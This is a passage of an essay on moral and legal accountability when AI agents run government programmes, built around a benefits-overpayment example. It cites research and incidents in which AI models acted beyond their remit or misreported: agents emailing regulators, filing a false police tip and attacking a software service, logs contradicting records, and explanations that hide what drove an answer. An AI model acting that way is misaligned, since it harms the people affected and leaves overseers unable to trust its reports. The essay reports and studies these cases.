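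For the minister, this would mean owing the 400 households an explanation, and probably an apology, even if he had been careful. This duty differs from the legal rule that an employer must pay for an employee's wrong, because money from the agency's budget would not satisfy it. If he had been careful, he could explain that he tested the agent properly and show the results.

The minister is less clearly in the driver's position. The driver hit the child himself, whereas the minister approved a programme months earlier and may never have heard of the payroll company. Kiener also argues that people may have a power to take responsibility, which could connect the minister to what the agent did. Champagne and Tonkens go further in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility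 in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does.

A promise like this can make it fair to demand an explanation from someone, and perhaps to remove them from their post. But it would be odd if the promise could make them guilty. If a mother offers to serve her son's prison sentence, her offer gives the court no reason to think she committed his crime.

Answering without fault therefore fills only part of the gap. It gives the households someone to question, but it will not satisfy those who want a culprit. It could also become a formality. A minister who apologises for every failure "without fault" and faces no consequences has given information and expressed regret, which falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense.

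### Blaming the agency itself

If no individual deserves enough blame, perhaps the organisation does. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be an agent in its own right, with judgements that are not just those of its members added together.

Suppose three officials must decide whether to launch the overpayment agent, and will do so only if both the records and the agent's calculations are reliable. The first official thinks both are reliable, the second doubts only the calculations, and the third doubts only the records. If they vote on each question separately, both pass by two votes to one and the agent goes live, even though two of the three officials think it should not. The launch follows from the panel's rules, and it would be strange to say it was simply what the members wanted.

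In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit set conditions for holding such a group responsible. It must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them. He also argued for holding such groups responsible on practical grounds, because if we blame only individuals, people can organise themselves so that the group does serious harm while no member is fully to blame.

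A ministry with a legal department, a research unit and a procedure for approving new systems seems to meet Pettit's conditions. It is less certain that the ministry still would after AI agents had replaced most of its staff. A group's judgement comes from its members noticing things, arguing and voting. An agency made up of a minister and an AI agent has few members to do this, and holding it responsible as a group agent comes close to blaming the software. So the remedy may work worst in the most automated agencies, where it would be most useful.

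Punishing a public body is also unsatisfying. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished, not just their companies. A fine on a bank at least costs its shareholders money, but a fine on a benefits agency comes out of public funds, to which the 400 households contribute.

One can also accept collective responsibility without treating the organisation as an agent. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) discusses the responsibility that people hold jointly and how to design institutions around it. He would prohibit weapons that operate with no human in the loop or supervising it, but thinks some weapons under human supervision may be acceptable. On such a view, the officials who launched the overpayment agent could be jointly responsible for the launch, even though none could have launched it alone.

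### When the deployer is a government

Most examples in this debate involve companies or armies, but a civilian government differs from a company in ways that make it more important to settle whether anyone is morally responsible.

The state can use force. The executive in Matthias's example can take the stairs if he dislikes the lift, but a household that ignores a demand from the benefits agency may lose the money anyway. Sparrow thinks the least we owe our enemies in war is that somebody accepts responsibility for killing them. Wrongly taking someone's money is far less serious than killing them, but a weaker version of the same reasoning applies. When the state takes something from people by force, they can reasonably expect a person to take responsibility for the decision and give reasons for it.

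The households also cannot leave, because people who need a benefit have only one state to claim it from. A bank's customers can move to another bank if its software treats them badly, so their staying is some evidence that they accept the risk. Matthias says that society as a whole sometimes chooses a risky technology because the overall benefits are greater. Governments can make that choice through a public vote, which is a point in their favour. But the savings in the overpayment programme go to all taxpayers, while the mistakes fall on a few hundred households that probably have little money.

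Finally, ministers accept their duties in advance. The best argument for leaving a gap open is that it would be unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not control. That objection is serious for an engineer who happened to work on the model, but weaker for a minister who sought office knowing that ministers answer for their departments. Danaher makes a similar point about command responsibility, the military rule that commanders answer for their troops. If a company's managers knew beforehand that they would answer for their robots, it would be fairer to blame them.

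He also warns about taking this too far. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for war crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Political consequences can be fair even when criminal punishment would not be, such as when a minister loses his job over an unforeseeable error. Nobody has a right to be a minister, and removing one requires much less proof of fault than punishing someone for a crime.

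Some philosophers would welcome certain responsibility gaps. Danaher's later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that machines can relieve people of choices in which every option does some wrong. A housing officer with one flat for two homeless families might be glad of that relief. But the family that doesn't get the flat may want to know that somebody weighed its claim, and the officer's relief is a poor reason to deny the family that knowledge.

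### The minister who was warned and the minister who was not

The positions give different answers in the two versions of the programme.

| Position | The minister knew about the 3% error rate | The failure was new |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap, following Matthias | Nobody is to blame for any particular demand | Nobody is to blame for any particular demand |
| Control over the risk | The minister answers for the risk, and is to blame if it was unreasonable | The minister answers for the launch, and is to blame only if the testing or monitoring was careless |
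| Answering without fault | The minister owes an explanation even if the risk was reasonable | The minister owes an explanation even though nobody could have foreseen the failure |
| Group agency | The agency is to blame if it knew the risk was unreasonable and went ahead | The agency is to blame only if it had no proper way of noticing new failures |

Matthias's argument is least convincing when the minister was warned. It gives the same result whether or not he had received a test report, and most people would think the report matters. Even Sparrow would say that the engineers passed responsibility for the error rate to whoever chose to use the system when they disclosed it.

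The warning still does not prove that the minister deserves blame. If caseworkers had been getting 5% of demands wrong, the agent would spare 200 households a mistake. His blame depends more on what else he could have done and how much it would have cost. He could have written to all the households before deducting any money, giving many of the 300 a chance to correct the error in time. If he refused to do so just to save on postage, he would be to blame at an error rate of 3%, and probably at 1%.

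In 2023 the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth Group, a private American insurer, over an algorithm called nH Predict. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) reports that the families alleged the algorithm refused care that physicians had approved, and that the company kept using it despite knowing that it had a 90% error rate. If the allegations are true, it would be hard to find a responsibility gap, because people at the company could see that the algorithm should be switched off without foreseeing which patient it would refuse next.

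The case for a responsibility gap is much stronger when the failure is new. On the day the payroll company changed its format, neither the minister nor the engineers had done anything wrong. But once somebody notices the failure, whoever lets the deductions continue is to blame for the later ones.

In an end-to-end programme, where the agent also handles the complaints, it may be months before anybody notices a mistake. Moral blame can reach further here than legal liability, because ignorance is sometimes a person's own fault. Although the minister could not have predicted the change in the records, he could easily have foreseen that mistakes would take longer to discover if no person read the complaints, and he had full control over whether to set the programme up that way.

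Suppose instead that the minister had told an official to read a sample of the complaints every day, and that the official had stopped the programme within a week. Some households would still have lost money, but it is hard to see what anyone should have done differently. No one would be to blame for those losses, though the minister would still owe the households an explanation.

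## Who can be questioned when there are no officials to call as witnesses?

The minister in the overpayment programme deserves more blame if engineers had warned him about the errors, so a forum has to find out whether they did. When an agent runs the programme end to end, the forum can still question the minister, the people who configured the agent and the supplier's engineers, but it has no caseworker, supervisor or reviewer to call. It may get a much more detailed record of each case than an office would have kept. That record can be excellent evidence of what the agent did to a household, but the forum can usually learn little from it about what the people in charge knew or wanted.

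### How forums get facts from officials

Congress can summon officials and demand documents, and someone who defies a valid subpoena can go to prison for up to a year. This threat is limited because the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch, decides whether to prosecute. Still, many officials testify, and some reveal records that outsiders had not known about. In July 1973, staff of the Senate committee investigating the Watergate burglary asked Alexander Butterfield, a former White House aide, whether President Nixon recorded his conversations. Butterfield told them about a secret taping system, and the tapes led to Nixon's resignation a year later.

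British select committees, which investigate government departments for parliament, rarely hear from caseworkers. Under government guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers and under their direction, and ministers normally choose who attends. The main exception is the accounting officer, usually the department's most senior civil servant, who answers personally to parliament for how the department spends money. A committee would therefore lose little if there were no caseworkers to call. A statutory public inquiry would lose more, because its chair can compel junior staff to give evidence and its lawyers can ask them what they told their superiors.

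In American civil cases, lawyers can sometimes take depositions from officials, as they did in the lawsuit over the humanities grants. Most large federal agencies also have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can see the agency's records and interview its employees. Inspectors general are supposed to be independent, but the president can dismiss them, and President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025.

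All of these forums need a reason to start asking questions, and it often comes from an employee who reports wrongdoing or leaks documents. American and British laws protect some employees who do this, including some who work for contractors. Protection for contractors' employees matters because they may be many of the people left in an agent-run programme.

### What American courts will not ask

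Even when officials make a decision themselves, US courts rarely let anyone question them about how they reached it. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers had questioned the secretary of agriculture at length about how he set maximum fees for livestock dealers in Kansas City, including how much of the evidence he read and whom he consulted. The Supreme Court said he should never have been questioned this way, because a judge could not be.

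*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) set out the exceptions. The secretary of transportation had approved a motorway through a park in Memphis without making formal findings. The Supreme Court said a judge could require officials to testify in such a case, because there might be no other way to review the decision. But if officials recorded their findings at the time, the challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before questioning them.

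An agent can write findings for all 10,000 households at almost no cost. Under *Overton Park*, those findings could make it harder to question anybody, even if the findings have little to do with what led the agent to its decisions. A court could refuse to accept machine-written findings as the agency's explanation, but it would then be awkward to accept the machine's demand as the agency's decision.

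The bad-faith exception also depends on evidence that officials tend to create when they need each other's help. In 2018 the Commerce Department said it was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Emails and testimony showed that Commerce officials had gone looking for a department to make that request, and in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the explanation as contrived. The Court had blocked a deposition of the commerce secretary, so the evidence had to come from documents and other officials. An agent could have written the justification without persuading anyone in another department, and the only evidence might then be the instruction to write it, if there was a written one.

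### Agents that do not leak

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a government staffed by agents would also have fewer whistleblowers. They list scandals that employees or soldiers exposed, including the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance Edward Snowden disclosed. A government will build its agents to keep secrets, so by default they will not report wrongdoing. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that officials may therefore give agents their most controversial work.

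This is a forecast, and it would be hard to observe even if it came true. Experience with commercial models is mixed. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 before its release in 2025, the model sometimes tried to email regulators or journalists about apparent fraud if testers had given it the tools and told it to act boldly. Agents can also make false reports. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. Even a government with nothing to hide would want to stop its agents from making reports like these, so the forecast is probably right about agents that a government has configured carefully.

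An agency that replaces most of its staff with AI agents also plausibly becomes much less likely to have a leak, because fewer people know about any given problem. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 87% if 100 people know (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), but only about 10% if five engineers know. These figures are only illustrative, since real people influence one another. But a leak that does happen could be far more complete, because one engineer may be able to copy the log of every case.

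A forum also cannot investigate an act that nobody can trace to the government, as in O'Keefe and colleagues' example of the hacked politician. People can generally verify whether a human is a federal officer, although immigration officers have recently begun wearing masks. Some evidence from private companies suggests that tracing an agent can take months. O'Keefe and Winter reported in November 2026 that independent researchers had only recently discovered that OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May. A court cannot order an agency to produce a log if nobody knows which agency to ask. This is hardly a problem with benefit demands, since the agency has to tell people whom to pay, but it could be one with hacking, surveillance or propaganda.

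### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls AI in secret national security work a "double black box." She explains in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that users and even programmers generally cannot tell how such a system reached its recommendation, and that official secrecy prevents outsiders from examining it. A member of Congress with full security clearance may get past the secrecy and still find that officials cannot explain the system's recommendation.

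Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, adds that the government can act too fast for anyone to intervene. He imagines a US military system that detects a foreign intrusion into the electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. and disables the attacker's air defences within three minutes. The president hears about it over breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it from the news. If a committee later questioned her, the president could truthfully say that she did not order the attack.

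Secrecy already reduces the number of people who work on a policy, which can help officials conceal their mistakes, according to an extract from Deeks's book in Miller Center's *Losing public law values*. Using agents reduces that number further. Patel (2025), reviewing the book in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, writes that the remaining people may lack information. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data used to train a system, particularly if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know whether an AI tool produced an important intelligence report, so they may not even know which incidents to investigate.

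Patel notes, though, that Congress has required officials to consider declassifying important opinions of the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance, and the public has learned how some programmes work from the released opinions.

Civilian agencies have a milder version of the same problem. A benefits agency may say that publishing its fraud checks would help people cheat, and its supplier may claim trade secrets. Courts can reject both arguments. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the law behind SyRI, a system for flagging possible welfare fraud, partly because the government had kept the risk model secret, so nobody could check it. When a government has to justify what it did, a court can treat a missing explanation as a reason to rule against it. American courts are much less likely to do this in national security cases, where they usually defer to the executive.

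### An agent's log and a human witness

A caseworker's file on a household might contain two lines of notes, and a year later she might remember nothing else. An agent's log can list every document it opened, every calculation and every message, with the time of each. But an agency that wants to save money may store only the final decisions. The log will also omit anything that happened outside the system, such as a conversation in the minister's office.

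An agent's log can be wrong, though it should not contain a nervous subordinate's evasions, because the agent has no career to protect and no reason to fear the minister. An entry showing that the agent queried the payroll database at 10:14 is usually good evidence that it did, because other software records the query automatically. The agent's own statement that it read the household's letter is only a claim, which it may have generated without opening the letter. One reason to keep the two kinds of entry apart is that one model in Kozachek and Srivastava's experiment often wrote files that contradicted the records.

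People can also trust a computer record too much. From 1999 the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting system, showed money missing. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. In a 2019 trial, a former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, testified that staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The judge later found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. In an agent-run programme, the most useful witnesses left may be people like Roll, who maintained the system but didn't decide any cases.

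The agent has no memory of the case. If a lawyer asks it a year later why it sent a demand, it can only interpret the log, as any other reader could. If the supplier has since replaced the model, the lawyer is questioning a different system.

The US judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) writes that an AI process "cannot be cross-examined". A lawyer can question an agent far more thoroughly than a person in one respect, by putting the same question in a hundred different ways. But a model, unlike a human witness, doesn't risk prosecution for lying under oath. Models also tend to go along with what a question implies, as McMahon thought ChatGPT had done with Fox, so a skilful lawyer might get whatever answer she wanted. The committee suggests that lawyers could instead challenge AI evidence by showing inconsistencies in earlier output or calling their own expert.

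The log is weakest as evidence of motive. An agent's standing instructions, which developers call a system prompt, show what somebody told it to do. Earlier drafts may reveal more. If a draft told the agent to write to households before deducting money, and somebody removed that line on 3 March, an inquiry can ask that person why. But a minister who wanted to punish districts that voted for the opposition could hide this motive by telling the agent to start "where recoveries will be highest", after checking that those were the same districts. A human analyst might have heard him joke about the election and could say so later.

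### Changing one fact and running the case again

An auditor can approximately recreate the conditions in which an agent made a decision about a family, change the surname and see whether the agent decides differently. Human officials cannot provide this kind of evidence, because nobody can take a caseworker back to the day of her decision.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out the method. A model receives a prompt X and produces a decision Y and an explanation Z:

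Y = f(X, U_Y)
Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)

U_Y and U_Z stand for everything else that affects the decision and the explanation, such as the model's training and the randomness in how it generates text. Researchers cannot observe most of these directly, so they change one thing in X and see whether Y changes. In the paper's example, the prompt describes Jordan staying late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the researchers add the word "secretly". If the decision changes, the word influenced it, and an explanation that does not mention the word is unfaithful. An explanation that cites the word when it made no difference is also unfaithful.

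In the overpayment case, an auditor could change the label on the payment from "monthly wage" to "back payment". She should run each version many times, because an agent may treat the same file differently each time. If the agent demands money in 98 of 100 runs with the old label and in 3 of 100 with the new one, the label was decisive. If it demands money in 60 runs with the old label and 55 with the new one, the family's treatment depended largely on chance, which they may find even more objectionable.

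The auditor needs the model version, instructions and settings that the agent used, and the data as it stood when the agent decided the case. Testing a newer model would be like questioning the caseworker's replacement. The auditor may also miss discrimination that works through other facts if she changes only one. The family's address and the language of its letters may still suggest the same ethnic background if she changes only the surname.

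| What the forum wants to know | The agent's log | Running the case again | Who would still have to testify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which record led to the wrong demand? | Lists the records the agent opened | Relabel the payment and see whether the demand disappears | Perhaps nobody |
| Did the family's surname affect the result? | Rarely shows this | Change the surname and compare the results | Perhaps nobody |
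| Did any official see the family's complaint? | Shows whether someone opened it | No help | Whoever opened it |
| Did the minister know about the error before the launch? | Shows only warnings sent through the system | No help | The minister, the engineers and anyone else at their meetings |
| Why did the minister choose these districts? | Shows the written instruction | No help | The minister and his advisers |

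### Whether stated reasons match what drove the answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful explanation can still be persuasive. In the equations above, the explanation Z depends partly on the decision Y, so a model can produce reasons to fit a decision it has already made.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models were then more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on models that write out their reasoning before answering. They slipped hints into the questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning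 mentioned it about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

These models are old now, but the problem remains. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's failures. It also says that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, so their conclusions vary between tasks and models. Testing only an agent's accuracy would not reveal the problem. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) cites an evaluation, RFEval, which reported that some reward-based training can make a model's reasoning less faithful without lowering its accuracy.

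A household may care less about the agent's reasoning than about what would have changed the result, which one can ask a model directly. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) treats the answer as faithful only if the model changes its decision when someone makes the suggested change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Harry Mayne and colleagues found that models usually suggested changes much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to suggest one too small to alter the decision. A household that followed this second kind of advice might send in a payslip and receive the same demand again.

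*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, argues that models' explanations do help people predict how the models will behave. People are also unreliable about their own reasons. In an experiment published by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the right. They said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. A caseworker's sincere account of why she sent a demand may be no more reliable. With an agent, though, an auditor can test the stated reason by running the case again.

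But the written reasoning is becoming a less dependable record, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Who holds the records

The executive or its supplier usually controls the log. In the United States, the Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve records of their decisions and essential transactions, and to destroy records only under rules that the national archivist has approved. An agent's final decision clearly seems to qualify. An agency might argue that the thousands of intermediate steps are more like scrap paper, but an auditor needs them to rerun a case. In Europe, data-protection law discourages agencies from keeping personal information longer than they need it. An agency that deletes its logs after 90 days might therefore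 be following a sensible privacy policy or getting rid of evidence.

Different rules apply to presidents' records. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), by DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, considers these rules by imagining a president who consults a purpose-built AI system in the Oval Office. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 may cover some of the system's training data, the president's inputs and the model's outputs. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could refuse to fund such a system unless it preserved enough prompts, outputs and logs to satisfy the Act. But the Act leaves a president in charge of his own records while he is in office, courts have mostly declined to supervise how he keeps them, and the public generally has to wait at least five years after he leaves for access. The public may therefore wait years to see an instruction that a president types to an agent, whereas people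 can request a cabinet secretary's instruction under freedom of information law because it is an agency record.

The president could also claim executive privilege, an issue that DiNapoli says deliberations with an AI system would raise. The Supreme Court recognised this privilege in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), though it still ordered Nixon to hand over his tapes for a criminal trial. One reason for the privilege is that advisers may be less frank if they expect the public to read what they say. This reason hardly applies to a model, which has no reputation to lose. But the court also thought that presidents must be free to explore options in private, and that does apply to what a president types. A court would probably recognise some privilege over the exchange and weigh it against the need for the evidence. That need could be unusually strong, because there would be no adviser who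 could later testify or write a memoir, and if the log stayed secret, only the president could give an account of the exchange.

Agencies have a narrower privilege that protects advice and discussion before a decision, but generally not the rules an agency applies to people. A benefits agent's system prompt looks much more like those rules than like advice, so a household would have a good argument for seeing it.

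### Using an agent's output as evidence

American judges have been considering a new rule for AI evidence, but they seem unlikely to adopt one soon. Expert witnesses in federal court must show that their methods are reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules was concerned that a party could avoid this requirement by presenting an AI system's output without an expert, for example through an employee who ran the system without knowing how it worked. Its proposed Rule 707, published in August 2025, would have applied the standards for experts to such "machine-generated" evidence.

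Most commenters thought that term was too broad. In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence and revised it to require advance notice and, in all but exceptional cases, to make the party offering the evidence call an expert. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them, unless other evidence, such as validation studies showing a low error rate, proves the system reliable.

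The committee held the revised draft back from comment so it could consult technology experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

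The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Under hearsay law, a witness generally cannot repeat another person's statement in court to prove that the statement is true. Bellin would extend this rule to statements by AI systems and use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit. The committee had thought hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement.

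Neither proposal would change much for the 400 households at first, because most benefit disputes go to administrative hearings, which the federal evidence rules do not govern. The rules would matter if a dispute reached a federal trial and the agency sent an official to testify that the AI agent had reported considering a family's letter. Under Bellin's approach, the family's lawyer could object that the official was repeating a statement by something she could not cross-examine. She could also ask for the log, which should show whether the agent ever opened the letter.

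## Does a leader without subordinates become more answerable or less?

If AI agents replaced the officials who carry out policy, the leader's responsibility for it would be easier to see. The leader would also be harder to stop, because nobody lower down could refuse an order, and those who hold the leader to account might learn of it late or never. Whether the leader became more answerable overall would depend largely on the courts, the legislature and the voters. No government works this way yet, so most of this argument is a forecast, though there is a long record of how subordinates behave.

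### Hamilton and the unitary executive

In *The Federalist 70*, published in March 1788, Alexander Hamilton defended the proposal to give the United States a single president, rather than several executives of equal rank or one who needed a council's consent. He argued that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". After a failure, each member blames the others or claims that the council overruled him, and few people take the trouble to find out the truth. New York's governor shared the power to appoint officials with a council. When scandalous appointments were made, the governor blamed the council members, and they blamed his nominations.

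Hamilton thought public censure mattered more than legal punishment for elected officials, because they prove unworthy of trust much more often than they commit crimes. Both censure and punishment require people to discover who misbehaved, and he expected them to watch one man more closely than a group. Thompson named this the problem of many hands nearly two centuries later. But Hamilton was objecting to people who could block the president's decisions, and he assumed the president would have subordinates.

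The US Constitution gives "the executive Power" to "a President". Supporters of the unitary executive theory conclude that the president must control everyone who exercises that power, and must answer for what they do. *A President Unbound* (Chemerinsky, 2026) traces the theory to young lawyers in the Reagan administration, including John Roberts, now chief justice. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Roberts wrote for a six-justice majority that Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. He quoted Hamilton on blame and argued that officials answer to the president, and the president to the people, only if the president can remove those officials.

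Dismissal is a crude way to control officials, since the president has to find out that one disobeyed and then replace them. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) notes that dismissal is only one part of a wider and less studied question, the president's right to direct officials. Rozenshtein recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders, "And nothing will happen." Agents could make it much easier for a president to direct the government.

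A leader also has an excuse when his orders have no effect. Suppose the minister in the overpayment example tells caseworkers to write to households before deducting money, and they don't. He can blame them, perhaps fairly. He can't blame an agent that follows its written instructions if the log records what those were. With agents, he also loses the excuse of being short of staff. As Rozenshtein points out, agencies have always had to choose which breaches of the law to pursue because they could not pursue them all. If an agent could pursue every one, the leader would have to defend leaving some alone.

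If agents do what the leader tells them, a policy would be easier to attribute to him, because no official could overrule him or quietly do something else. Engineers and suppliers would still contribute to the result.

### A model of the president's opinions

In the October 2025 lecture that introduced the "unitary artificial executive", Rozenshtein warned that AI could make complete presidential control practical for the first time. One person cannot supervise 400 agencies and nearly three million employees. But developers could train a model on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts, and agencies could then check every memo and recommendation against it. To keep the model accurate, staff would occasionally show the president a sample of its decisions and ask whether he agreed.

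Even a diligent president can follow only 20 or 30 major issues. The model would generate an opinion on everything else. It might compare a rule on wetland permits with the president's energy policy, or guidance on organic labels with his farm plans, even if he had never thought about such permits or labels. The abstract of Rozenshtein's paper, circulated by the Law and Technology Workshop (2025), describes an executive branch that "thinks with the President's mind".

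In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview recorded that December, Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein how this would work. Rozenshtein compared the model to an oracle that officials must consult before they act. He added that agents could also take over decisions on individual cases, which make up most government work. For example, a government could put every asylum application through a scoring model set to be as strict or generous as the president liked.

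There is little real-world evidence so far. In early 2025 DOGE emailed federal employees to ask what they had done that week. In his lecture, Rozenshtein presents this as a case of AI judging whether people's work was essential, but he told Goldsmith that he did not know how far DOGE had got with it. Goldsmith doubted that the US government was competent enough to build the full system within three to five years. Rozenshtein largely agreed, but thought that even a 10% increase in a president's power would matter a great deal.

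Rozenshtein uses the system to test the unitary executive theory. If presidents should control the executive branch because the whole nation elects them, then a model that applies their preferences to millions of decisions looks like perfect democratic accountability. He calls this the theory's "absurd, yet logical, conclusion". A supporter of the theory could accept that conclusion, so a better objection is that the president did not make most of these decisions.

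### Is a predicted preference an instruction?

Suppose the model infers from a president's speeches about benefit fraud that he would want the agency to take money from households without writing to them first. If a committee asks, he can truthfully say he never ordered it.

Rulers have long defended themselves by saying that they did not order what their subordinates did. In 1170 four knights heard Henry II of England rage against Thomas Becket, the archbishop of Canterbury, and killed Becket in his cathedral. Henry swore that he had not ordered the murder, but he accepted that his words had led to it and did public penance. The knights guessed what their ruler wanted once, while a model would do so thousands of times a day, mostly on matters that nobody would ever bring to the president's attention.

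The president may also have no preference for a model to predict. In September 2025 American forces twice struck a boat that the government said was smuggling drugs from Venezuela. President Trump later said that he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein suspected that Trump would have ordered it if he had expected no bad publicity, in which case Trump's preference depended on how people reacted afterwards. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable, but replied that officials also have to guess them and that a model only has to predict them better than officials do. That is a fair test of a model's usefulness to presidents, but an official who guesses wrongly can at least be made to answer for her judgement.

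Some legal scholarship suggests that a prediction is not enough. Roisman (2021) argues that presidents have a legal duty to deliberate before they exercise their powers, and a president can't deliberate about a question he has never heard of. However, Congress gives many powers to agency heads rather than the president, so a court might ask whether the agency head had considered the matter. Renan (2020), in *The President's Two Bodies*, distinguishes the person in office from the continuing institution, and lists the legal status of presidential tweets among the disputes this distinction creates. A model trained on tweets could turn the person's passing moods into the institution's policy.

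Showing the president a sample of decisions would be an unreliable way to catch rare errors. Suppose the model makes a million decisions a year and the president reviews 20 a week, or about 1,000 a year. If 400 of the million contain the back-payment error, the chance that he sees at least one of them is about 33% (1 − 0.9996¹⁰⁰⁰), and he would still have to recognise it as an error.

A predicted preference is therefore not an instruction, but the president should answer for deciding to let a model act on its predictions. His position would be much like that of the minister who launched the overpayment agent. It would be false to claim that he personally decided each case, though that claim is what makes the model look so democratic.

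### A model that advises the president

DiNapoli expects AI to change the presidency more by sending information up to the president than by sending the president's views down. He imagines an Oval Office model that the president would use through a single interface, with separate agents behind it drawing on classified and unclassified data. Each agent could cover a cabinet department or a kind of work, such as briefings or legal analysis. With such a model, John F. Kennedy could have heard from his advisers during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and then asked the model to assess his options.

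In this version the president makes the decisions, so it is clear whose they are. DiNapoli worries more about whether the decisions would be good, since a model that flatters the president could create an echo chamber. Hamilton's complaint that a council is "almost always a cloak" for the faults of the person it advises also applies to the model. A president could claim that the model had recommended a disastrous strike, and the model could not tell a newspaper that he had ignored its warnings.

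The law requires presidents to make some decisions themselves. DiNapoli cites *McElrath v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court recognised that a president cannot delegate certain acts. He also cites the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which has concluded that only the president may decide whether to approve a bill. In 2005 the same office advised that an aide could use a machine to sign a bill for the president, as long as the president had decided to approve it. By that reasoning, an AI agent could apply the signature only after the president had made that decision.

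A president who approved whatever the model recommended would still formally be deciding, and so would satisfy this rule on paper. DiNapoli asks whether the Constitution also requires presidents to keep their independent judgement, a question courts have not settled. He mentions a survey by the software company SAP in which 44% of senior executives said they would override a decision they had already planned because of advice from AI. A software company's survey of business executives is weak evidence about presidents, but it is easy to imagine a president being tempted to defer to AI in the same way.

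DiNapoli also wonders whether agents that replaced cabinet members would count as "Officers of the United States". The Senate has to confirm cabinet members, and senators question them at hearings before voting. If the agents did not count as officers, a president could avoid those hearings by leaving cabinet posts empty and using agents instead.

### People who can refuse

The strongest reason to expect a leader without subordinates to be less accountable is that human subordinates sometimes refuse unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the law protects federal employees from punishment at work for refusing to break it. Employees may also refuse because they fear prosecution under a later president or find an order repugnant. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* adds that they may want to avoid damage to their reputations and the unpleasantness of litigation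 or congressional oversight. An AI agent by default has none of these reasons to refuse. *Law-Following AI* calls agents that are not designed to obey the law "AI henchmen" and warns that they may carry out unlawful orders more readily than human employees.

Presidents are largely immune from prosecution, so their subordinates' fear of prosecution matters more. When the Supreme Court granted that immunity in 2024, Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president ordering navy commandos to assassinate a rival. An article in Lawfare points out that the commandos would have a legal duty to refuse even if the president were immune. It also quotes Goldsmith calling the threat of prosecuting subordinates "a very powerful check".

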